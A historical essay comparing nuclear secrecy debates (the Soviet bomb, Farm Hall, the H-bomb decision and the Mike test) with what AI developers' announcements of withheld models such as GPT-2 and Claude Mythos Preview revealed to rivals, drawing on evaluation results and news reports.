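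The Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. On 20 August, the Soviet State Defence Committee created a Special Committee under Beria to direct the atomic project, which now received a large share of the country's scarce money and labour. Holloway argues from this sequence that Soviet leaders did not grasp the bomb's importance until the Americans used it. In his account, Stalin told Kurchatov and the munitions commissar in mid-August that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power, and asked them to build a bomb as quickly as possible.

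Kurchatov therefore learned little about feasibility from Hiroshima, but his superiors became willing to pay for more of the work. They now had proof that the spies' reports were genuine. They also had a much stronger motive, since a country they distrusted had a weapon they lacked. These two effects are hard to separate from each other and from the end of the war, which freed factories and workers for other projects.

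The United States gave away more on 12 August, when it published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report after its author, the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. He described the main methods of separating uranium isotopes and explained how graphite reactors made plutonium, so anyone could now read what Fermi had reluctantly kept secret in 1940. He also told the story of the withheld fission papers. He left out implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze the plutonium.

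The Los Alamos chapter of Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* explains which kinds of experiment the physicists did and lists the questions they had faced, even where Smyth withheld the results. One question was how readily neutrons of different speeds cause fission in each uranium isotope. A foreign laboratory still had to measure the answers, but it no longer had to work out which measurements mattered.

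Soviet spies had already described several of the same methods, and Kurchatov could check what they had sent against the official American report. His managers could also give the published report to engineers who had no clearance to see stolen documents.

Historians disagree about how much time this information saved. Holloway cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, which implies that spying saved two or three years. Alex Wellerstein, whose *Restricted Data* (2021) is a history of American nuclear secrecy, is wary of the idea that there was a single atomic secret to lose. He has questioned how much time stolen designs could save a programme that lacked uranium. He also describes the Smyth Report as partly a security measure, because American scientists could discuss what it contained but not what it left out.

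The time each country took to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test gives some support to this caution. The United States ran its first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested a bomb two years and seven months later. The Soviet Union ran its first on 25 December 1946 and needed two years and eight months, even though it had the Smyth Report and Fuchs's description and knew that the method worked. The war had devastated much of the country, so it might have taken far longer without this help. But if knowing that a bomb was possible had been half the work, one would expect the Soviet Union to have been faster than the United States.

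### The physicists at Farm Hall

Unlike the Soviets, a group of captured German scientists had no stolen papers when they heard the news of Hiroshima. The Allies held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, from July 1945 to January 1946 and secretly recorded their conversations. *Bomb Apologetics*, by Bernstein and Cassidy, contains excerpts with a commentary on the physics.

Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the British officer in charge told Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Hahn told the others, who did not believe it. Heisenberg suggested that some American "dilettante" had bluffed his government. He said the Allies might have ten tons of enriched uranium, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to tell him 50 kilograms would be enough. Heisenberg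 replied that he would not commit himself, and that nobody there knew whether a bomb needed 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms.

At nine o'clock the German physicists at Farm Hall heard the official announcement and accepted that the news was true. The same evening they began to work out how the Allies had done it. The original translation, GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, records the chemist Paul Harteck suggesting a hundred thousand mass spectrographs, machines that separate isotopes with magnets, each yielding about a milligram of uranium-235 a day. Karl Wirtz suggested diffusion. The Americans had used both methods, though on a different scale from the one Harteck proposed. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker thought isotope separation was the most likely route because Allied interrogators had shown more interest in it than in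 anything else.

Later that evening Heisenberg tried to explain to Hahn how large the bomb must be. To split all the nuclei in about a kilogram of uranium, he reasoned, the neutrons must double about 80 times. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions, in a random direction each time, so the distance it covers grows with the square root of the number of steps:

6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

He said that a lump of uranium-235 with that radius would weigh "about a ton". Bernstein and Cassidy point out that it would actually weigh 13 tons, which was more than any bomber of the war could carry.

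The arithmetic was a smaller mistake than the method. Heisenberg had assumed that the lump must be large enough to contain the whole 80-step walk. In fact a chain reaction grows as soon as more neutrons appear inside the lump than escape through its surface, and the size at which the two balance is the critical radius. On 14 August, eight days after Hiroshima, he gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with the right theory. For a sphere of uranium inside a thick shell that reflects neutrons back, the critical radius is

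R = (π ÷ 2) × √(D ÷ ν)

where D measures how quickly neutrons spread through the material and ν how quickly they multiply. He now got 6.2 centimetres. A uranium sphere of that size weighs about 19 kilograms, roughly 660 times less than one with a radius of 54 centimetres.

*Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) finds that Heisenberg's calculation was essentially the one Los Alamos had taught its new staff in 1943, and that he apparently made no bomb calculation before this lecture. He had told Hahn on 6 August that he had "never worked it out" because he did not believe anyone could obtain pure uranium-235, a reason that the bombing of Hiroshima removed.

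Heisenberg could also get a rough idea from the announcement of how much uranium a bomb needed. The Americans had dropped the bomb from an aircraft, so it could not contain 13 tons of uranium. Knowing that a device works lets a good physicist rule out some designs. By the time of the lecture, Heisenberg had also learned about the bomb's explosive power and the size of the project from official broadcasts and newspapers, so he knew more than the fact that the bomb existed.

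Farm Hall would be the clearest evidence for Wiener's claim if it were certain that Heisenberg hadn't already known roughly how much material a bomb needed. Meyer and Schwarz argue that he had known. A German army report of 1942 estimated that a bomb needed between 10 and 100 kilograms, and they think the figure must have come from him. Officials also remembered him saying that year that a bomb would be about the size of a pineapple. In Meyer and Schwarz's view, he spoke of tons at Farm Hall in case the British were listening, because he hoped to bargain with German reactor research. They think he used the 54-centimetre calculation to give Hahn, a chemist, a simple picture.

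This explanation is strained. A month earlier Heisenberg had laughed at the suggestion that there might be microphones, and Meyer and Schwarz admit there is no hard evidence that he had done the full calculation. Bernstein and Cassidy call the idea that he was hiding a deeper understanding from Hahn absurd. But Hahn's memory of 50 kilograms and the 1942 report suggest that Heisenberg had once known of a smaller figure, even if he never derived it. On either account, he knew the necessary physics before Hiroshima, and the news gave him a reason to use it. He only had to work out the theory, which took about a week, whereas separating 19 kilograms of uranium-235 would have taken the sort of industry that Germany had decided in 1942 it could not afford.

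An error in the other direction had already helped the Allies. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres, which was much too small and made a bomb look easier to build than it was. Their memorandum helped to start the British work whose conclusions Soviet spies later reported to Moscow. A mistaken belief that a technology is feasible can lead people to invest in it as readily as a correct one.

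### The proposals to tell Moscow first

Some people who knew about the bomb concluded that secrecy could not last and that the United States should use the time it had to reach an agreement. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made this case to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell Stalin that the project existed, without giving technical details, before the bomb was ready and while their countries were still allies. He feared that a surprise would start an arms race. Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea in September and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians.

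The Franck Report of 11 June 1945, by seven scientists at the University of Chicago, argued that Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years whatever the United States concealed, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make international control harder to achieve. James Franck chaired the group, which included Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy six years earlier. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of other nations. Within a week the government's scientific panel, which included Fermi, reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

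In a memorandum of 11 September 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, urged Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly and offer to stop improving and making atomic weapons if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. He thought that negotiating with the bomb "ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust. The cabinet was divided when it discussed his proposal on 21 September, his last day in office. Truman chose to work through the United Nations instead, but the talks there failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on building. After the Soviet test, American scientists and officials argued over restraint again, this time about the hydrogen bomb.

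The Franck Report correctly predicted how much time secrecy would gain. Nobody can know whether disclosure would have led to an agreement, and Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. But Bohr's proposal would have given away less than Roosevelt and Churchill supposed, because the Soviets already knew from their spies what he wanted to tell them. At Potsdam, Truman told Stalin little that was new and offered him nothing in return.

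### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest parallel is the change in Soviet leaders' behavior after Hiroshima. Experts at rival AI companies may already believe, as Kurchatov did, that a capability is within reach, but may still lack the money to pursue it. A public pause could help them persuade their directors or governments to fund the work. A developer therefore cannot rule out this effect just because experts already expect the capability.

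Unlike a detonation, a company's statement does not prove that a capability exists. Heisenberg, for example, told the others at Farm Hall that about a year earlier a Foreign Office contact had reported an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Asked whether this was possible, he had said no "with complete conviction". Even on 6 August, a brief report of the bombing did not persuade him, and he changed his mind only after hearing the official announcement. If a company says it has paused but releases no evidence, its statement is more like the Dresden threat than the bombing of Hiroshima. If it publishes test results so that outsiders can trust the pause, it also gives rivals better reason to believe the capability exists.

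Rival AI developers also start with different expectations than the German scientists did. Hahn had thought that a bomb was 20 years away, and Heisenberg had stopped considering one for the war. AI developers already spend heavily because they expect models to keep improving, and they can test each other's released products. A pause announcement is unlikely to produce a reversal like Heisenberg's if it concerns a capability that most of them expect. It would reveal more if it concerned a method that others had tried and abandoned, as the Germans had abandoned carbon.

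A competing AI company also faces smaller physical obstacles than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors before it could use what it knew, whereas the company already has computing power and staff. Theft also yields more, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while Fuchs could pass on a description of the plutonium bomb but not the plutonium.

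## The proposals to renounce or postpone the hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Over the next four months a small group of American scientists and officials argued in secret about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". Some wanted the president to announce that the United States would not build it. Their debate is probably the closest historical precedent for announcing an AI pause, because they had to work out how a government could publicly renounce a weapon without helping others to make one.

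### A public statement without the method

The Super was supposed to use the heat of a fission bomb to make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release energy. It would probably also need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. On 30 October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported on whether to begin a crash programme to build it. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present endorsed such an effort.

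The committee recommended declassifying enough about the Super for a public statement of policy. The statement could name deuterium as the main source of energy. It should explain that nobody could explore the weapon without developing and test-firing it, describe the destruction it would cause, and make clear that it had no known peaceful use. It should also say that the United States did not wish to develop the weapon. The committee saw no need to mention how a bomb might ignite the deuterium, or tritium's role.

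Foreign scientists would therefore have learned what fuel the weapon used, which they already knew, but not how to ignite it. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sent Truman the commissioners' views on 9 November. Lilienthal (1949) wrote in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* that the general principles were so well known that discussing them would release no secrets.

The committee's list did not include the odds of success. Three of the five commissioners also wanted a public renunciation, but they suggested that Truman include the chances of producing the weapon. They put these at better than even and thought the work would take at least about three years. This might have been the most valuable part of the statement to a rival, since it gave the best-informed experts' judgment of whether the weapon was feasible. An AI developer could explain what harm it fears from a model without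 publishing its training method or its estimate of how soon others could build the same thing.

The technical details that the committee wanted to leave out turned out to be worth very little. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant calculated that the Super would need far more tritium than its designers had assumed. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then found that the deuterium, even if ignited, would probably lose heat faster than the reactions replaced it. Bethe concluded that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong, and that anyone who followed the version known to the spy Klaus Fuchs would have failed too.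 So publishing the full technical details in 1949 might have misled Soviet designers more than it helped them. But nobody knew that then, and a developer deciding what to disclose can't count on its secrets being wrong.

The committee disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the Super. They thought the country could set an example, and that mankind would be better off without "a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" until world opinion changed. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted Truman to declare the programme wrong on ethical grounds and invite other nations to join a pledge against it. The committee explained that some members would make the American commitment depend on the Soviet reply. On the risk of cheating, Fermi and Rabi wrote that even without inspectors, existing instruments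 would very probably detect a test, and that nobody could be sure the weapon worked without testing it.

Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss were the two commissioners who opposed a public renunciation. Dean objected that it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly on the bomb, would alarm Western Europe and would have no good effect on the Kremlin. Both men preferred to approach Moscow through secret diplomatic channels first and, if that failed, to develop the bomb and say so publicly. Henry Smyth, another commissioner, replied in effect that a decision not to develop the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to develop it. He wanted an early review if new negotiations failed, but did not want to specify in advance what would change the policy.

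### How the secret debate came out

On 1 November, two days after the committee reported, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, who was defending atomic secrecy on television, mentioned that American scientists were secretly trying to make a superbomb. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the government kept quiet and hoped nobody had noticed. By his account, only one newspaper story appeared in November, but in mid-January the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop and then the reporter James Reston wrote about the dispute at greater length.

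Truman was furious with the Alsops. By 19 January he had told Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, that he wanted an early recommendation because public discussion was spreading. On 31 January he met for seven minutes with his three advisers on the question: Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the defense secretary. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice.

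The commissioners had warned Truman in November that this might happen. They said public discussion was inescapable and would rest on conjecture, leaks and inflammatory remarks unless he gave the country the essential facts himself. They added that so many people knew about the Super that even a decision not to build it could hardly stay secret. The leak probably taught Soviet physicists nothing about the design, but it did more damage in Washington by making Truman hurry to decide before a public debate could begin.

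Secrecy had also limited Truman's options. In Bundy's view, Truman chose correctly between the two his advisers gave him, building the bomb or renouncing it unilaterally. Nobody suggested to him a ban on thermonuclear tests, which would have let both countries continue their theoretical work. Fermi and Rabi had an idea close to such a ban, but Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to develop it.

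Truman announced his decision the same day in deliberately understated terms. He said he had directed the commission "to continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. *The New York Times* reported the next morning that he had ordered the bomb built, and a secret order in March did call for an all-out effort. His wording protected the technical details but could not hide the decision. If a company describes a safety pause as a routine schedule change, its rivals may likewise infer the real reason.

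### What Soviet designers had already begun

On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked in the Soviet programme, gives the date in *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996). The order looks like a direct response, and the announcement may well have hastened it or made it more ambitious.

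But Soviet scientists had been working on a hydrogen bomb for years. Yakov Zeldovich's group had studied deuterium explosions since 1946, and Fuchs had passed on American ideas. In June 1948 the government set up a second group under Igor Tamm. That autumn one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, proposed a different design with alternating layers of light fuel and uranium around a fission bomb. His colleague Vitaly Ginzburg soon suggested lithium deuteride, a solid that could replace liquid deuterium and produce tritium during the explosion. All this happened before the American committee met. In 1950 the Soviet leadership therefore had an existing project it could expand, as it had greatly expanded its atomic bomb project after Hiroshima.

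Truman's announcement was also weak evidence that a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Six months later, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still said it was impossible to tell whether any thermonuclear weapon would work or make economic sense. The United States might have ordered the programme whether or not the bomb was possible, because it was worried about Soviet work. A rival could learn from the order that the Americans were serious, which might be reason enough to compete, but not that they knew how to build the bomb.

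Sakharov thought a public renunciation would not have stopped the Soviet programme. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that Stalin and his circle already understood the weapon's potential, and would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness. His testimony is hard to dismiss because he later campaigned for disarmament, though he was a young physicist in 1949 and did not take part in Stalin's decisions. American officials had similar doubts. Acheson could not understand why Oppenheimer and James Conant, another committee member, expected the Soviets to follow an American example, and Bundy agreed that neither man ever gave a solid reason.

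The case for waiting did not depend entirely on Soviet goodwill. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later compared the two countries' tests. By Bundy's account, York concluded that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion and still had time to match it, protected in the meantime by a far larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepted the technical argument but thought that no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had got the bomb first. AI developers with a comfortable lead may similarly be able to pause without lasting disadvantage but unable to convince their investors of this.

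### The attempt to postpone the first test

The Americans found a workable design soon after the old one failed. Edward Teller and Ulam made the breakthrough in early 1951 (Chadwick, 2026, *The spark of the Super*). By the spring of 1952 the United States was preparing to test the idea in a huge device called Mike. Acheson had meanwhile appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bundy as secretary. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American military research during the war, was also a member.

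On 6 May Bush suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised the same, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). The proposal required no inspectors on Soviet territory, because each side could detect the other's tests. Bush offered it only as an illustration. John Ferguson, a State Department official, doubted that it would be useful. The United States was insisting at the United Nations that any disarmament agreement begin with disclosure and verification, and he feared that an agreement without inspection would make those steps look unnecessary.

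By the summer the panel was considering whether to delay Mike. *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952) enclosed minutes of its June meeting, with the visiting experts' names left out. An expert on the Soviet Union saw no reason to postpone larger weapons, since the Soviets would work on them in any case. A scientist disagreed, because he thought an American success would greatly stimulate Soviet development and doubted that the Soviet Union would necessarily have gone ahead without it.

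These two views imply different advice because Truman's order had left open whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, and a successful test would settle that. Before the Mike test, a ban on testing would have required each government to give up only the hope of such a weapon. Afterwards, the United States would have to give up a weapon it knew it could build, and the Soviet Union would know that its own search could succeed. Bush testified in 1954 that the test ended any chance of the one simple agreement he had thought possible. He had also wanted to leave the decision to the next president because the test was scheduled for only days before the election.

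Military leaders saw delay as the greater danger. In a 1952 letter that the State Department later published, a defence official warned that it would be "disastrous" if the Russians acquired about a hundred deliverable thermonuclear weapons first. On 9 October a committee of the National Security Council rejected postponement. Truman reportedly would have welcomed a technical reason to wait until after the election, but he did not order a delay. Mike exploded at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific on 1 November, local time, releasing about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

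The government then tried to say as little as possible about the explosion. The National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952) records that the secretary of defense opposed any announcement, partly because one might complicate an investigation into security breaches by servicemen who had described the explosion in letters home. On 16 November the Atomic Energy Commission released a three-paragraph statement that mentioned only "experiments contributing to" thermonuclear weapons research. The FAS, an association of American scientists, reprinted it.

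### What the debris could reveal

Any country that collected Mike's fallout could learn far more than the announcement revealed. In the successful design, radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate mass of fuel before it burns. Compressed fuel reacts faster, so it loses less of its heat before the reaction can spread, and the bomb no longer needs large amounts of tritium. The compression also packs so many neutrons into the explosion that a uranium nucleus can absorb more than a dozen of them almost at once, then decay into elements heavier than any in nature. Scientists discovered two such elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. A skilled laboratory could infer from the proportions of the heavy isotopes that something had compressed the fuel far more strongly than chemical explosives can.

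Bush had good reason to worry about this. He had chaired the panel that reviewed the evidence of the first Soviet atomic test, and he testified that this evidence had revealed the type of bomb and something of how the Soviets had made it. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that Sakharov could easily have deduced the compression from Mike's debris. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb of this kind on 22 November 1955, three years after Mike, and Bethe thought it would have needed about that long to analyse the fallout and build the weapon. York considered it "very probable" that the Soviet bomb would have come much later without the American test.

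Bethe admitted, however, that he could not prove the Soviets had used the debris, and Hirsch and Mathews did not claim to know whether they had. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reported mixed reviews of their theory. Soviet accounts published later weigh against it. Sakharov recalled in his *Memoirs* that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, wrote with two colleagues in *The Way It Was* (1996) that Soviet debris analysis was not yet good enough to produce useful results.

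The sequence of Soviet designs fits their account better. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested Sakharov's layered bomb, which American analysts did not consider a true hydrogen bomb. That November its leaders approved a larger version of the same design, and the designers turned to strong compression only in the spring of 1954. They would hardly have spent more than a year on the weaker approach if the fallout had already shown them the better one. Some people have proposed that a spy at Los Alamos revealed it instead, but historians called the evidence sketchy, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009). Soviet leaders still learned from Mike that the Americans had produced an enormous thermonuclear explosion, which may have encouraged them to keep looking.

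The British may have been better at reading fallout. Bethe said they told him in 1960 that they had discovered the role of compression by analysing debris from the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had given them. Chadwick, however, describes both British and Soviet progress as independent. If Bethe's account is right, the Soviet Union unintentionally revealed the essential idea to Britain by testing its bomb.

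For an AI company, the nearest equivalent to debris is access to the model. Competitors can question a released model, study its answers and train their own models on them. They can't do this with an unreleased model, even if they know from a pause announcement that it exists. A public pause that also delays release therefore withholds the best evidence of how the model works.

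## What followed when AI developers announced dangerous models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt, and said it would hold back the full version because people might misuse it. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the AI companies, points out that Amodei led the research team that built it. OpenAI published a paper and released a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model.

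In August 2019, months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size that they had trained themselves. OpenAI had been releasing larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and it released the full model in November.

OpenAI's announcement clearly helped cause this copy, since Gokaslan and Cohen set out to reproduce GPT-2. But they learned more from the paper than from the decision to withhold the model. The paper described the model's size and structure and how OpenAI collected the training data, and anyone could try the small version and see that the method worked. Withholding the weights does little to delay a copy when the method is public and training is cheap. Later announcements have revealed less of the method, and far fewer organisations can afford to train a comparable model.

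### What Anthropic announced about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the general public. The company considered it unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive work, would get access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that the members were 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks.

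Outsiders learned a good deal from Anthropic's announcement. It gave examples of flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which collected Chinese reactions, reports that Anthropic also said some of the model's hacking ability had emerged from general improvements rather than deliberate training. A rival could therefore conclude that a better general model would be enough, without any special method.

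Chinese commentators drew further conclusions from the price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Cyber Zen Heart, a widely read technology account, considered the price alongside leaked documents that described a tier "larger than Opus", Anthropic's top line until then, and concluded that the company had built a new and bigger class of model. It also remarked that Anthropic was keeping people from using its strongest model while telling them exactly how strong it was.

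Anthropic did withhold the model itself. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, expected this to hurt trailing companies that learn from the leaders' models.

The strength of the feasibility signal depends on what rivals had expected. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry association that Anthropic and OpenAI helped found, argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a well-known software engineering test would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% in early 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. The association thought AI models' ability to find real flaws was also on trend.

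Other evidence suggests that Mythos's skill at writing exploits was more surprising than its skill at finding flaws. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and called Mythos Preview a major advance in that skill. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview substantially exceeded that trend. A rival that followed the field would therefore have learned little about finding flaws, which it already expected models to do well, and more about exploits.

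Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, after strengthening its safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei gave these dates in October in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Amodei added that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that many companies had used the time to secure their systems. The newsletter thezvi reprinted the reply.

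In June, Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public called Fable, which had strict guardrails on cyber use, according to SC Magazine UK. Mythos itself remained available only to vetted organisations. The American government also temporarily restricted exports of both models, which Fortune (2026) called a ban.

Amodei's claim is plausible, but he was listing costly decisions to answer a critic, so he had a reason to stress the cost. He was also describing the cost of withholding a model, not of announcing it. Anthropic said nothing publicly about Mythos for much of those four months, and its competitors were improving their models then too.

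### Unauthorized access on the day of the announcement

A few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic did not confirm the details but said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's system. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company saw no indication that the activity had gone further.

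One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The group then guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly kept using Mythos for at least two weeks, though not for cyberattacks.

The group was already looking for unreleased models, so its access to Mythos within hours of learning the model's location is not clear evidence that the announcement acted as a location signal. The Next Web reported that the group's chat channel existed to gather intelligence on such models, and an earlier security lapse at Anthropic had revealed that Mythos existed. The announcement may have told the group when to try, but its members got in because Anthropic was running the model for outside partners at an address they could guess. The same would have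 been true if Anthropic had recruited those partners without announcing the model.

The reports describe people using a running model, with no suggestion that anyone copied its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He added that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so. He was guessing about China, but the lack of reports doesn't rule it out, since a competent spy would try to leave no trace.

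### GPT-5.5 and the timing test

An announcement can have caused a rival's model only if the rival had time to build it afterward. Pretraining typically takes three to six months, according to a person quoted in OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic’s Mythos*, and later training and testing take more time. A company that already has a suitable model can respond faster by training it further in the dangerous skill. If a rival matches the capability sooner than either route allows, the announcement was not the cause. A later match might be a response to the announcement or might have happened anyway.

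OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that some employees at the chipmaker Nvidia had already been testing it for several weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* described a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the model, codenamed "Spud" inside the company, had finished pretraining. News of the memo came out in late March. If pretraining took at least three months, OpenAI began it by the end of 2025, before Anthropic had a Mythos-class model.

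AISI tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

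The identical scores do not show that the models were equally good, because a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", that no model had finished before. Both simulated networks lacked active defenders, so the results may not apply to well-protected companies.

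OpenAI had nonetheless built a model, GPT-5.5, that could do what Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release, and it would have had that model even if Anthropic had kept Mythos secret. At most, the announcement could have influenced decisions in the last two weeks before the release, such as the release date or the safeguards. OpenAI delayed access for software developers while it added cybersecurity guardrails. Competitors who work on the same problem with similar methods often arrive at the same result without a signal, as the fission researchers in New York and Paris did in 1939.

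### Whether slower developers caught up faster

The announcement was more useful to companies further behind the frontier. Many of them, particularly in China, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI estimated how far the best of these trailed the leading closed models on cyber tasks. It matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

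The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it was closer to Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government body CAISI, also found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

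The Mythos announcement is unlikely to explain much of this narrowing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 about ten weeks after the announcement, which is too soon for a response that included pretraining. AISI also tested V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that on short tasks it matched a closed model released five months earlier, in November 2025. That puts V4-Pro's release around April 2026, so the decisions behind it almost certainly came before the announcement too.

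If the announcement had no effect, a developer 4 to 7 months behind would match the April version of Mythos between August and November 2026. A much earlier match would suggest that the news had helped. This range is only a rough guide, because AISI warned that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models, although, as Aspen Digital noted, it was better than GLM-5.2. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came much closer to Mythos. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, gave Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, a later version than the one Anthropic had announced in April:

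| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Nobody had independently verified these figures when Z.ai published them. Constantin reported that Anthropic went further in October and said GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits.

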